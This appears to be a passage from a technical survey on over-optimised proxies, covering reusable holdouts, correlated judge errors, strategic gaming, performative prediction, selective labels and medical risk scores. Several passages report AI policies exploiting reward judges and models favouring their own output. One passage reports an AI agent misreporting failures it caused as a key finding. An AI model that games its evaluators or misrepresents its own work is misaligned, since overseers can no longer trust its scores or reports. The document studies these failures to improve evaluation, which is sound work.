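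The combined system typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline. However, Akter and colleagues counted a decline as noticeable only once the policy's win rate had fallen below 50%. A policy whose win rate peaked at 70% could lose most of its advantage before crossing that threshold, so an alarm three checkpoints earlier might still come well after the turning point.

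## How held-out measures lose their independence

The procedure for finding the turning point works only if the held-out measure stays independent of training, and a developer can lose that independence without training on the held-out data. If they keep using the same test set to choose between policies, their choices start to fit that set. A judge used as the held-out measure may make the same mistakes as the reward model. Training can also change the policy's outputs so much that the measure is no longer accurate.

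### Choosing with the same data too often

In the earlier example of ten equally good checkpoints, the best-looking one had an average measured win rate of about 63.4%, although its true rate was 60%. With 20 such checkpoints the average rises to about 64.1%, because the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Both figures assume independent errors, but in practice the checkpoints answer the same prompts and share part of the error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure for 20 checkpoints is about 62.9%.

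Repeated testing also produces false discoveries. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon about testing many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne until one looks significant. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

A developer who lists all the tests in advance can correct for their number, but this correction no longer works if each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the resulting error can be. They generated a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 records each, and gave every record 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No rule can predict such labels correctly more than 50% of the time. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets,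 combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out set. Its measured accuracy was over 63%.

A short calculation gives the same figure. In 10,000 records, a useless attribute's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of 0.01. The procedure kept an attribute if its correlation was at least that large in both sets and had the same sign. About 5% of useless attributes, or roughly 500, pass this test, and their average correlation in the held-out set is about 0.015. Adding up 500 of them shifts the total towards the right label by about 7.6. The total has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, so the shift is 0.34 standard deviations, enough to predict the label correctly 63% of the time.

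A team might try hundreds of small changes to its training data and keep each one that slightly raises the held-out score. Much of the total gain could then be luck, even if no single change looks suspicious.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out set. The developer can examine the training set freely. To check a result, such as a model's accuracy, they submit it to the algorithm, which does the following:

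1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the held-out set roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average plus fresh noise, and deducts one from a budget.
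5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that no single held-out record can change the probability of any answer by much. The developer therefore learns very little about individual records and can't fit a model to their quirks.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. For a given accuracy, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, and the number of failed checks can grow almost as fast as the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy estimate of 63%. When 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the procedure still found a good classifier.

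The constants in the proof are very large, however. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, and they used smaller ones in their experiment. They also analyse a simpler method, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. It works because few sequences of answers are possible. After 19 checks with at most two failures, for example, there are only 191 possible sequences, so the data can have influenced the developer's 20th question in at most 191 ways.

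The table compares how many held-out examples a developer would need to run 20 checks with a 95% probability that all 20 held-out averages are within five percentage points of the truth. The first four rows use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, and the last uses the constants in the Thresholdout proof.

| How the developer runs the 20 checks | Held-out examples |
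|---|---|
| All chosen in advance, one set | 1,340 |
| Each chosen after the last result, a new set every time | 26,700 in total |
| Each chosen after the last result, one set, pass or fail only | 3,500 |
| The same, stopping after two failures | 2,200 |
| Each chosen after the last result, Thresholdout with a budget of five | 23 million |

For a few dozen checks, reporting less detail from each one is the most useful precaution. A team that sees only "pass" or "fail" can safely reuse a set of moderate size, whereas exact scores to several decimal places reveal far more about the set. Thresholdout's formal guarantee needs fewer examples than using a fresh set for each check only beyond about 15,000 checks.

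Reusing a held-out set also saves less work when evaluating chatbots than when evaluating models that predict fixed labels, because raters have to judge each checkpoint's new answers anyway. Reuse only spares the developer from finding new prompts, so if prompts are plentiful, the developer may as well draw new ones each time.

Repeated use of a benchmark doesn't always make it much less reliable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents repeatedly adjust training methods to improve scores on public safety benchmarks. The strongest methods also reduced the same failures on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and in larger models. Much of the improvement was therefore real, though a separate benchmark was needed to establish that.

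### When repeated tests reveal what the evaluator looks for

New questions prevent a developer from fitting the old ones, but repeated tests can still reveal which kinds of task the evaluator tends to use. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in which the developer wants a high published score and the evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, wants a model that does well on all of them.

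If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no reason to improve anything else. Drawing a task at random from a private pool gives the developer a reason to prepare for everything that might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. A score from one task is very noisy, and using k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but the developer also sees k tasks in every round.

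Suppose there are N tasks in total and the developer begins with an accurate idea of their importance. After t rounds, Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4 × kt / (kt + N)

times the largest difference in score that any two models could have on a task. With 400 tasks and one task per round, the limit after five rounds is about 5% of that difference. With ten tasks per round, it is 44%. Once the developer has seen more than a third as many tasks as exist, the formula gives over 100%, which is no limit at all. It therefore shows how long the evaluator is protected, and not how fast a real developer would exploit what it learns.

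Drawing new tasks from the same distribution doesn't solve the problem, because the developer is learning the distribution. The evaluator also has to identify what the tests miss, for example from users' reports of failures, and change the mix of tasks. In a simulation built from 48 AI models' results on exam questions, the loss kept growing without such corrections, but rose and then fell when they were made. The simulation included no real developers, but the same problem could arise inside a company if the training team sees detailed results from the evaluation team every week.

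### Errors that judges share

Neither Thresholdout nor a secret test set helps if the held-out judge is wrong in the same way as the training judge. If both overrate long answers, the training and held-out averages will agree, and Thresholdout will not detect the error.

A held-out judge's overall error rate doesn't show how many of its errors it shares with the training judge. Suppose the training judge accepts 20% of bad answers and a stronger held-out judge accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, the held-out judge catches 90% of the bad answers that get past the training judge. If the held-out judge errs only where the training judge also errs, it catches half of them. Optimisation makes this problem worse because it steers the policy towards answers that the training judge accepts, so the relevant error rate is the held-out judge's rate on those answers.

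In Gupta and Joshi's review, some policies trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict also fooled the gold judge, and they reached an 89.6% win rate in creative writing on a separate chat benchmark. Policies trained with judges that did not reason had exploited those judges at every size tested. A developer who looked only at the gold score and the benchmark would have concluded that reasoning judges prevented this exploitation.

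Model judges can also favour their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that six recent models, tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, preferred their own output to better work by people. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could increase it.

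The bias seems to be weaker between different models from the same family. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges scoring stories favoured their own family only slightly. This single experiment covered only stories, but it suggests that using a judge from another developer may remove only a small part of the shared error.

### Training on one measure can weaken another

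A held-out measure can also become less accurate during training. For example, a company might count how many customers come back with the same question within a day. Before training, a low count may be a good sign that the chatbot solved the problem. If the company then trains the chatbot on a judge that gives confident answers higher scores, customers may stop asking because the answers sound final, whether or not they work. The count is then a worse measure of success, even though the company never trained on it.

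The length-penalty experiment described earlier had a similar side effect. The policy's stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. In July 2026, researchers who trained one small model in a single coding environment reported that training on one check sometimes weakened other checks they had kept out of training. They did only a few dozen runs, which is too few to show how common this is.

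A judge can also become less useful as the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. This result comes from outside training, so it doesn't show what happens during a training run, but it is a good reason not to rely on accuracy measured at the start of one.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Detecting a large change may not require many labels. Suppose people identify 200 bad answers from each stage, and the judge accepts 10% of the early ones and 40% of the late ones. The standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so the 30-point rise would be easy to detect.

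### New data, different judges and human labels

Replacing the test set regularly works well against repeated use, provided the developer also keeps one set untouched for the final comparison. It works less well against the other problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test questions. Yet the same training methods did poorly when they changed the type or difficulty of the questions. More questions of the original kind would probably not have revealed this weakness.

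Using several judges from different families helps less than their number suggests. A study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The usual formula for averaging m judges whose errors have correlation ρ is

effective number of judges = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if the correlation is about 0.44. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.3. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Another study had more success with a method that allows for shared errors, but neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning. A second family of judges still helps, but a ninth adds almost nothing.

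Human labels come from outside this group of models, but their value depends on how the developer uses them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy learned from its own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Because the policy trained on those labels, they were no longer an independent check. A developer needs to decide in advance which human labels will correct the reward and which will test the result.

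People can share a judge's errors too, as the evaluators who accepted more wrong answers after RLHF did, but experts who know the task well are less likely to. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff recognised the mistake. In the November tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when graded by hand, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

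Real outcomes, such as whether a customer's software works a week later, usually arrive too slowly to guide each training step, but the delay also makes them harder to overuse. After each release, a developer can compare them with the judge's scores, starting with the cases that scored highest but still went wrong.

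## What carries over to scores that rank cases for people

A team that sorts its queue by a severity score is also selecting on an imperfect proxy, but sorting alone does not change the cases. The score starts to behave like an over-optimised reward when using it changes the cases it will score next, their outcomes, or the labels used to test and retrain it.

| Situation | What responds to the score | Typical failure |
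|---|---|---|
| Ranking a fixed list once | Nothing | The top cases are less severe than their scores suggest |
| Strategic classification | What people do or report | Minor cases get high scores |
| Performative prediction | The outcomes themselves | The record makes the score look better or worse than it is |
| Selective labels | Which cases anyone checks | Misses never enter the record |

Ranking a fixed list applies pressure once. In the other three situations the pressure can build up from one round to the next.

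### Ranking a fixed list once

Suppose a team receives 1,000 cases and can review 50. True severity follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds independent error with the same variance. The top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so with a perfect score the team would review cases with an average severity of 2.06. The noisy score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the 50 highest-scoring cases have an average score of 2.92. The shrinkage factor from the theory section is one half here, so their average true severity is 1.46.

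The selected cases are less severe on average than their scores suggest, but more severe than a random selection, which would average 0. Being stricter also helps in this model, since the ten highest-scoring cases have an average severity of about 1.88. The main loss is the severe cases left out, as only about 20 of the 50 most severe make the list.

The top of the list can be worse than this if the errors depend on severity, for example because dramatic wording raises the scores of minor cases. Best-of-n has the same weakness. But the team's capacity limits the optimisation pressure. Taking the top 5% of cases corresponds to a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats, about the same as best-of-50. It rises only if the queue grows faster than the team. Reviewing 50 cases out of 100,000 would be 7.6 nats.

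### People who change their cases to get a score

People can start to optimise for a score once they learn what raises it. Suppose a support desk receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are urgent, and its scoring system puts requests containing the words "cannot work" first. Initially 80 of the urgent requests and 45 of the others contain the phrase, so 64% of the requests at the front are urgent. Once people learn about the phrase, all 100 urgent requests and 450 of the others include it, and the urgent share at the front falls to 18%. The average score has risen, but the score has become a worse guide to urgency, much as happens with an over-optimised policy.

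Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, knows the rule and can change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change that gets him accepted instead of rejected if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features.

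"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates highly with success at school. Parents can respond by filling the attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants to accept homes with more than 100 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs 0.02. If the bar is 100 books, every home with at least one book gains by reaching it. If the bar is 200, only homes that started with more than 100 do. The school then accepts the right homes, but a family with 150 books has to buy 50 that it doesn't want.

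This remedy requires Jury to know the costs, and it works less well if they vary between people. If books cost rich families almost nothing, no bar will separate a rich home with 20 books from a poor one with 120. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, but proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is intractable (NP-hard). Keeping the rule secret is unreliable, because details leak and people can work out the rule from its decisions.

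Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the effect of gaming in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones, and they could earn money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how an ordinary model made its decision, its predictive performance dropped by 23% on average. The researchers had also paid people to change particular habits, and found that outgoing texts were easy to manipulate, while calls and incoming messages were harder. The performance of a model that accounted for these differences dropped by only about 8%.

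The participants were explicitly invited to game the app, so the 23% is not an estimate for severity scores in general. But people also game real scores uninvited. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a Colombian welfare programme in which officials learned the eligibility formula. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Gaming can be hard to tell from improvement. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model revised scientific papers over ten rounds to raise their scores from an AI reviewer, with instructions not to change the content in any profound way. Scores rose for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%. The average increase was statistically significant, but it isn't enough to show gaming, because clearer writing can also make a paper better.

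Another defence is to check claims, because the chance of being caught raises the expected cost of faking. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can reach the required score by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by misreporting assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught would leave the applicant 2 worse off than getting away with it. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant misreports. If it catches 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

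The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%. Auditing much more than that would deter nobody else in this example, and audits sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore conclude that the best level of auditing is just enough to deter gaming. Their result is theoretical and assumes that applicants know the audit rate and respond to it rationally.

### Scores that change what they predict

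A score can also change outcomes when nobody is trying to game it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the prediction partly fulfils itself.

In a version of their simplest model, riskier borrowers would default 70% of the time and safer ones 30% if the score had no effect. Acting on a prediction moves a group's default rate further from 50% than this baseline, by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The bank first predicts 70% for the riskier group, and 75% of them default. It retrains and predicts 75%, and 76.25% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at about 76.7%, where they match the outcomes.

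Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. The bank's records would show a perfectly calibrated score, with no sign that the score had raised the riskier group's default rate by 6.7 percentage points.

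A bank that cared only about accuracy could do more harm. If it predicted default rates of 90% for the riskier group and 10% for the safer one, the actual rates would be 80% and 20%. The predictions would no longer be calibrated and riskier borrowers would default more often, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

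Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. Suppose a factory services every machine with a predicted chance of breaking down above 20%. One group of machines would break down 40% of the time without servicing and 10% of the time with it. The score predicts 40%, so the factory services the machines and 10% break down. A model retrained on these records predicts 10%, so the factory stops servicing them and the rate returns to 40%. Retraining never settles, because no prediction matches the outcome it leads to. In the 1950s economists proved that a matching prediction exists if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, but here the breakdown rate jumps at the 20% cut-off.

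The factory can avoid this by recording which machines it serviced and predicting what would happen without servicing. To do that, it needs some comparable machines that it did not service. Scores that warn of medical emergencies have the same problem whenever doctors act on the warning.

### Scores that decide which cases get checked

Even if people and outcomes do not respond to the score, the labels may depend on it. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes its core as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decisions that system is supposed to improve.

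Suppose the team with 1,000 cases reviews its top 50 and finds that 30 are severe. It knows that 60% of its reviews were worthwhile, but it doesn't know how many severe cases it missed. Its records would be the same whether 2% or 10% of the other 950 were severe. At 2%, it missed 19 and found 61% of all severe cases. At 10%, it missed 95 and found only 24%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that no analysis of the reviewed cases can overcome this without further assumptions. The records from the reviewed cases would be the same even if every unreviewed case were severe, so a method that is valid whether or not they all are has to allow for the possibility that all 950 are severe. Checking only the flagged records is nevertheless common practice, according to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study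 of errors in AI-generated labels.

Retraining can make the misses worse. Suppose the score underrates reports written in poor English. Nobody checks them, so the severe ones are never labelled as severe. If the team treats unchecked reports as harmless, the next model learns to associate poor English with harmless reports and ranks such reports even lower. Leaving unchecked reports out of the training data avoids this error, but the next model still has no evidence about them.

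*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) offers a partial solution called contraction, which compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of 100 similar defendants. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 that the model rates riskiest, and compares the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the strict judge's 70. This works because the outcomes of all 90 are known. The method requires the judges to receive similar cases, and it can't be used to evaluate the model on defendants whom even the lenient judge would detain.

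### A random sample of low-scored cases

The direct solution is to check some low-scored cases chosen at random. This sample is the equivalent of held-out data, because the score cannot steer the check away from its own mistakes. If 2% of low-scored cases are severe, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.98^n

which first reaches 95% at n = 149. If 149 checks find none, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of low-scored cases are severe. (For a pool of only 950 cases, 138 checks are enough, because the team never draws the same case twice.)

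This check can reveal a serious problem, but it can't measure the rate of missed cases precisely. If the true rate were 2%, the team would expect to find about three severe cases in 149 checks. Finding three is compatible with any rate from about 0.4% to 5.8%, or between 4 and 55 missed cases out of 950. To rule out five or more missed cases, the team would have to check about 430 of the 950 and find none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no other way of choosing cases can do much better than random sampling at showing that few were missed.

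A low miss rate can also sound better than it is when it is measured against all cases. If 1% of cases are severe and the team has shown that missed severe cases make up at most 0.5% of all cases, it may still be missing half of the severe ones.

The 149 checks are about three times what the team can review for one list, but the team can spread them over several lists. If it receives a new list of 1,000 cases every day and gives five of its 50 daily reviews to random low-scored cases, it will have done 150 checks after 30 days. The average severity of the cases it reviews falls from 1.46 to about 1.33, so the audit reduces the benefit of ranking by about 9%.

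The team can learn more from its checks by sampling some score ranges more heavily, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *Who Is the Regression About?* notes that misses tend to be most numerous among the records most likely to be flagged. This is a good reason to check more cases just below the cut-off, but the team still needs to check a few with the lowest scores, because the score may be systematically wrong there. Reviewers should not see the scores, since they may look less carefully at low-scoring cases.

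A team that uses the missed cases to improve its score needs a fresh sample to test the new version, as with other held-out data.

The US Internal Revenue Service has done something like this for years. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year as well as those it selects for their risk. It uses the random audits, not the risk-selected ones, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train its risk model. There are far fewer random audits than risk-selected ones. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) draws on 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014, compared with 791,900 risk-selected audits in 2014 alone.

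Henderson and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which returns to audit. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment did well at finding unpaid tax, but a model trained on those returns gave substantially biased estimates of the national total. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias. But random audits burden people who paid what they owed, and the IRS has faced pressure to do fewer.

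### The worst case is not always the one to handle first

All of these problems concern whether the score measures severity. Even a perfect severity score can put cases in the wrong order if the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. Suppose acting on case A would reduce its harm from 9 units to 8, and acting on case B would reduce its harm from 6 units to 1. Case A is more severe, but acting on case B prevents five times as much harm. A priority score also has to account for how long each case takes to handle and how much worse it gets while it waits.

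Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied this difference in a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students in New York. Randomly chosen students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. Because the reminders were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of reminding only half of the students, chosen in various ways. Without reminders, 36.5% would have applied by the deadline in 2017. Reminding the half who seemed least likely to apply would have raised this to about 38.5%, while reminding the half with the largest estimated benefit would have raised it to 41.2%. Choosing by need would have captured less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, which is worse than choosing at random, since a random half would capture about half of the gain.

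A reminder probably can't persuade someone who is far from applying. The best rule in the study used a simple model in which a reminder adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of applying. If that amount is 0.4, the chance of applying rises from 5% to 7.3%, from 50% to 59.9%, or from 95% to 96.6%, so students whose chance is near 50% gain most. Reminding the half of students with the largest predicted gains captured about 75% of the total benefit.

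The result of choosing people by risk depends on the action taken. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, analysed five randomised trials of actions that included cash grants to poor families, acupuncture for headaches and smaller school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk of a bad outcome tended to benefit more, but the relationship was noisy. Choosing people by risk looked somewhat better than choosing at random, though the difference was within the margin of error in every trial.

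Choosing people by predicted benefit did significantly better than choosing them by risk in only one of the five trials, the one on class sizes. This is probably because benefit is hard to predict, since nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. When Sharma and Wilder ranked people using information from their actual outcomes, choosing by benefit did much better in all five trials. No real score could have that information, so the result shows how much might be gained from better predictions. It does not justify replacing a severity score with a poor estimate of benefit.

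There can also be good reasons to help the worst-off first even if others would benefit more. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a programme for unemployed people in which the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The prediction would be of little use to someone who wanted the programme to shorten unemployment as much as possible, but someone who thought that people facing the longest unemployment had the strongest claim to help could still rank by it. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) treats finding the worst-off as a goal in its own right. An organisation has to decide which of these aims its queue serves before it can test whether the score is any good.

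## Observed performance of medical risk and severity scores

Hospitals record much of what later happens to their patients, so researchers can check medical scores against outcomes more easily than they can check most other priority scores. A score can do badly in such a check for several reasons. It may accurately predict something other than what staff care about. It may work where its developers built it but less well elsewhere. Or its use may have changed treatment, outcomes or records. Of the three, this is the closest equivalent to optimisation pressure on a reward model.

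Most of the documented failures in medicine come from a wrong target or poor transfer, which cause problems from the first day of use. They show that a deployed score can be a poor proxy, but they are weak evidence that using a score makes it a worse one, because optimisation pressure causes problems only once people act on the score.

### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores at an academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored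 above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At every score level, Black patients were sicker than white patients, so the gap was not confined to the extreme cases that strict selection picks out. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

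The score did not use race. Its developer trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in the health system. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost. Testing the score on held-out cost data would not have revealed this, just as testing on new prompts reveals little when the same reward model grades the answers.

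Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a score without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which nobody can know in advance, so a real score would probably raise the Black share by less.

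A second experiment better shows what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new scores in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on held-out patients. The table describes the 3% of patients each score ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
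| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three scores predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy, but changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

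The researchers took their findings to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost and kept the rest of the method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result came from a prototype, and they were still working on a version for general use when the paper was published.

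The score clearly had the wrong target. In the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer explains that the health system ran the score three times a year to produce a list of patients. Nothing in the study suggests that patients or doctors were trying to raise the scores. The nearest parallel is a reward model whose raters preferred the wrong answers, a flaw present before any optimisation.

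### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a sepsis risk score that updates every 15 minutes for each patient. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score's AUC was 0.63. Epic's information sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to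 Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

With an alert threshold of 6, the score flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It caught 843 cases, about one for every eight stays it flagged. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught only 18% of the cases, so the score did better than chance. But doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

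Part of the gap between these results and Epic's comes from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The score also used antibiotics as an input, so it could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

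A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that a sepsis model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time using all the data, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, in which case the last is barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent ability to warn doctors of sepsis therefore came from data recorded after they had begun to suspect or test for it.

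The first version also transferred poorly. Its AUC in outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. These studies did not all define sepsis or time the predictions in the same way, so differences between hospitals do not fully explain the range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals that avoids much of this problem. The score did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

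### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The new version had the higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four systems had tuned the new version beforehand, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from tuning.

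The next table gives the new version's results when each system sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
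| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Even after local tuning, the same score meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but four out of five flagged visits there did not involve sepsis, because sepsis is rare. Out of 10,000 visits, about 180 involve sepsis, and the score flags 108 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 9,820, or about 390 false alarms.

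The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, since Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the score caught about 42% of the cases there.

The new version depends less on doctors' suspicions, which reduces the problem of the wrong target. Its AUC remained between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (all common steps when doctors suspect sepsis). Its performance still varies between sites.

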